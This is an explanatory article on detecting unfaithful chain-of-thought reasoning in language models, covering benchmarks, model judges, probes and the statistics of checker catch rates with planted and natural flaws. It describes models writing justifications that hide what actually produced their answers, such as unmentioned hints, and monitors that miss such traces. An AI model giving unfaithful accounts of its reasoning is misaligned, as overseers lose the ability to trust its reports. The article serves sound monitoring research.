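Shen and colleagues then tested eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful traces. The best was usually a language model that read and judged the whole trace. They scored each method by F1, a 0-to-100 score that combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method flags. They describe model judges as typically scoring 65 to 77, but half of the best judge's 16 scores are below 65.

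They also conclude that stronger models write misleading traces that are harder to detect. The best judge had an F1 score of 68 to 79 on traces from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and only 42 to 55 on traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash. But F1 also falls when unfaithful traces are rarer, even if the judge is no worse at spotting them. A judge that catches 80 per cent of unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others has an F1 of 71 if 30 per cent of the traces are unfaithful, and 44 if only 10 per cent are. In the benchmark, random guessing also did worse on Gemini's traces (14 to 35, against 35 to 44 on Llama's), so at least part of the drop probably isn't due to Gemini's traces being more deceptive.

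### Beating a trivial rule

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, audited the benchmark by testing how well one could identify unfaithful traces knowing only whether the answer was wrong. The answer was wrong in 233 of the 340 traces coded "unfaithful" and 281 of the 963 coded "faithful". Labelling every trace with a wrong answer "unfaithful" therefore catches 69 per cent of the unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 29 per cent of the rest, without using the reasoning. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires an answer key, but any method that claims to detect unfaithfulness ought to beat it.

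They compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen unfaithful trace a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are results for 633 traces on which they could run every method:

| Method | All traces | Traces with right answers | Traces with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
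| Deleting steps (a bigger effect on the answer counts as faithful) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Only the model judge beat the trivial rule, and it did worst on traces where the model had made a mistake, which included most of the unfaithful traces. Counting the steps in each trace scored 0.58, better than some of the purpose-built methods.

Deleting steps, which relies on the same idea as Basu and Chakraborty's necessity score, did worse than guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which really solved a problem can often work out the answer again when it loses a step, while a justification built around a fixed answer falls apart. They conclude that the method measures how tightly the answer and the reasoning are coupled. But the experts' labels are based on visible signs, so the result shows that the method and the labels disagree,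 not which is closer to the truth.

Reversing the score would raise it to 0.65, but reversing a score after seeing the data means tuning it on those data. Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the test on traces they made by giving models hints. The score again pointed the wrong way, at 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. They caution that these traces were likely to produce that result, because the faithful ones all came from problems the model could solve without help.

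The meaning of the labels also needed checking, because the benchmark's documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Its maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026, after somebody reported the mismatch. The labels themselves were unaffected, but anyone who had relied on the documentation would have swapped the results for right and wrong answers.

### An audit in numbers

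You can't work out how often an approved explanation is flawed from a benchmark score alone, because that also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a company has 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are flawed, and a checker that catches 80 per cent of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the sound ones. The checker accepts 20 flawed explanations and 810 sound ones.

| Checks passed | Flawed explanations left | Sound explanations left | Flawed share |
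|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One checker | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Two checkers with independent errors | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |
| Two checkers with the same errors | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

In general, if p is the share of explanations that are flawed, c the share of flawed ones that the checker catches, and r the share of sound ones that it wrongly rejects:

flawed share after checking = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

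If half of the explanations were flawed, 18 per cent of those the same checker accepted would be flawed. Of the 170 explanations that the first checker rejects, 90 are sound, so a company that treated every rejection as proof of a flaw would be wrong more than half the time.

A second checker is worth adding only if its errors differ from the first's. The earlier evidence on shared mistakes suggests that real checkers fall somewhere between the last two rows. A company can find out where its own pair falls by running both checkers on the same known flaws and counting how many both miss.

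### Planting flaws to measure the catch rate

This example assumes that 100 of the company's explanations are flawed. In practice, the company wouldn't know that number and would have to estimate the checker's catch rate, usually by planting flaws in explanations and counting how many the checker finds.

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step. They had a model replace one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical version, for example by swapping a plus for a minus. They showed judges the steps up to and including that one and asked whether the last step followed. To measure false alarms, they repeated the test with the original step.

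| Judge | Planted flaws caught | Sound steps wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 no longer looks best when the right-hand column is taken into account. When the judges had to search a whole solution for errors, they wrongly reported one in 40 to 55 per cent of the error-free solutions. Mittal and Arike test whether a step follows from earlier ones, which they call faithfulness but which is a question of validity.

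All three judges caught the same 79.8 per cent of the flaws. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 72 per cent, so they tended to catch the same flaws. Mittal and Arike estimate that the three together could catch more than 98 per cent. But if the panel rejected a step whenever any judge objected, and the judges' false alarms were independent, it would also reject about 44 per cent of sound steps.

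The same approach works for summaries. A company could take 200 reasoning traces with summaries, each checked by a person to confirm that it keeps every caveat that could change the reader's decision. A model would damage one caveat in each of 100 summaries by deleting it, making it vaguer, or moving it away from the claim it qualifies. The same model would lightly reword the other 100 without changing their meaning, so that the checker can't identify the damaged ones by their style. If the checker flagged 80 of the damaged summaries and 10 of the others, its estimated catch rate would be 80 per cent, give or take 8 points, and its estimated false-alarm rate would be 10 per cent, give or take 6.

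The checker needs to see the trace as well as the summary. In another experiment, Mittal and Arike deleted steps from the middle of the solutions and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70 per cent of the middle steps gone, the judges still gave average scores of about 3. A grader that was told which steps were missing gave 2.2. This grader, GPT-4.1, was also one of the judges, so the reference scores aren't fully independent. Still, the result suggests that a text can look complete after losing most of its middle, and a summary without its most important caveat probably would too.

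With a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, the company can estimate how common flaws are from the share of explanations that the checker rejects:

p = (share rejected − r) / (c − r)

In the example, this gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10 per cent, which is right.

### Why planted flaws may be too easy

That estimate is reliable only if the checker catches natural flaws as often as planted ones. Suppose it caught 95 per cent of the planted flaws but only 80 per cent of the natural ones. The company would conclude that 8.2 per cent of all its explanations were flawed, and 0.5 per cent of those the checker accepted. The true figure for the accepted explanations would be 2.4 per cent, almost five times as high, and the planted-flaw test would not reveal the error.

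There is good reason to expect checkers to catch planted flaws more often than natural ones. The person or model planting a flaw knows that it is one, but a natural flaw is often something the explainer believed, and a checker with similar training may believe it too. The better verifier in Mermigkis and colleagues' pipeline missed some natural errors but no planted ones.

Planted flaws also tend to be clear-cut. In Mittal and Arike's experiment, o4-mini caught 93 per cent of swapped numbers and 95 per cent of swapped mathematical operators, but 81 per cent of steps that the model had moderately reworded (a sample of only 37). The steps it correctly flagged contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. An explanation of a diagnosis or a loan decision is mostly prose, so it gives the checker fewer precise details to check.

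Banerjee and colleagues give an example of a natural flaw that deleting sentences would not produce. A bank customer writes in Hindi that money has left their account but hasn't arrived. A model summarises this in English as a failed transaction. The short summary sounds sensible, but it could send the bank's staff looking for a payment that never went through instead of one that got stuck halfway.

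Angdembay and colleagues compared planted and natural unfaithfulness. They gave models a maths problem with its correct answer and told them to write a justification, then compared these traces with ones in which the models had solved the problem themselves. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, could tell the two kinds of trace apart in all seven models they tried. But the probes showed no significant ability to pick out the unfaithful traces among those the experts had labelled.

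A subtler way of planting flaws worked a little better. The researchers collected problems that a model had got wrong and then got right after a hint that its reasoning didn't mention. A probe trained on these traces from Llama-3.1-8B had some success with the experts' labels for wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.62. The same procedure failed for Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems. When the researchers asked again without a hint, 59 per cent of the problems came out right, so the hint may not have caused all of the switches, and some of the planted flaws may not have been flaws.

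The best protection is for people to read a random sample of the explanations the checker has accepted. This is slow, because accepted flaws are rare. If the readers find none in 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. With 400, they would expect to find about 10 flaws if the rate is 2.4 per cent and 2 if it is 0.5 per cent, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. Testing with planted flaws takes much less work and is still useful for comparing checkers or noticing that one has become worse, as long as nobody assumes that the checker catches natural errors at the same rate.

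### A test for each question

Sun argues that no single measure is enough for every task and kind of explanation. An explanation can pass the right test for one property and still be bad in some other way. This table gives a usable test for each of the five questions you can ask about an explanation, and a bad explanation that would pass it.

| Question | A usable test | A bad explanation that would pass |
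|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right? | Compare the answer with a trusted source that the model didn't supply. | "36 + 59 = 95, because sums of this size usually end in 5." |
| Do the stated reasons support it? | Use a proof checker if the claim is formal. Otherwise, use a checker with a known catch rate on planted false steps. | "All buildings with flat roofs are Art Deco. This one has a flat roof, so it is Art Deco." |
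| Do the reasons describe what produced it? | Add a hint, and when it changes the answer, see whether the explanation says so. | "The professor favours distance from the Sun, and I confirmed it against temperature records", from a model that looked at no records. |
| Does the summary keep what matters? | List the caveats in the source that could change the decision, and look for each one in the summary. | A summary that keeps every caveat and adds that a heating engineer approved the plan, which the source never mentions. |
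| Does the reader judge better for having read it? | Give some people the explanation and others only the answer, at random, with right and wrong answers in both groups. | An invented account of the model's reasoning that sounds confident when the answer is right and hesitant when it is wrong. |
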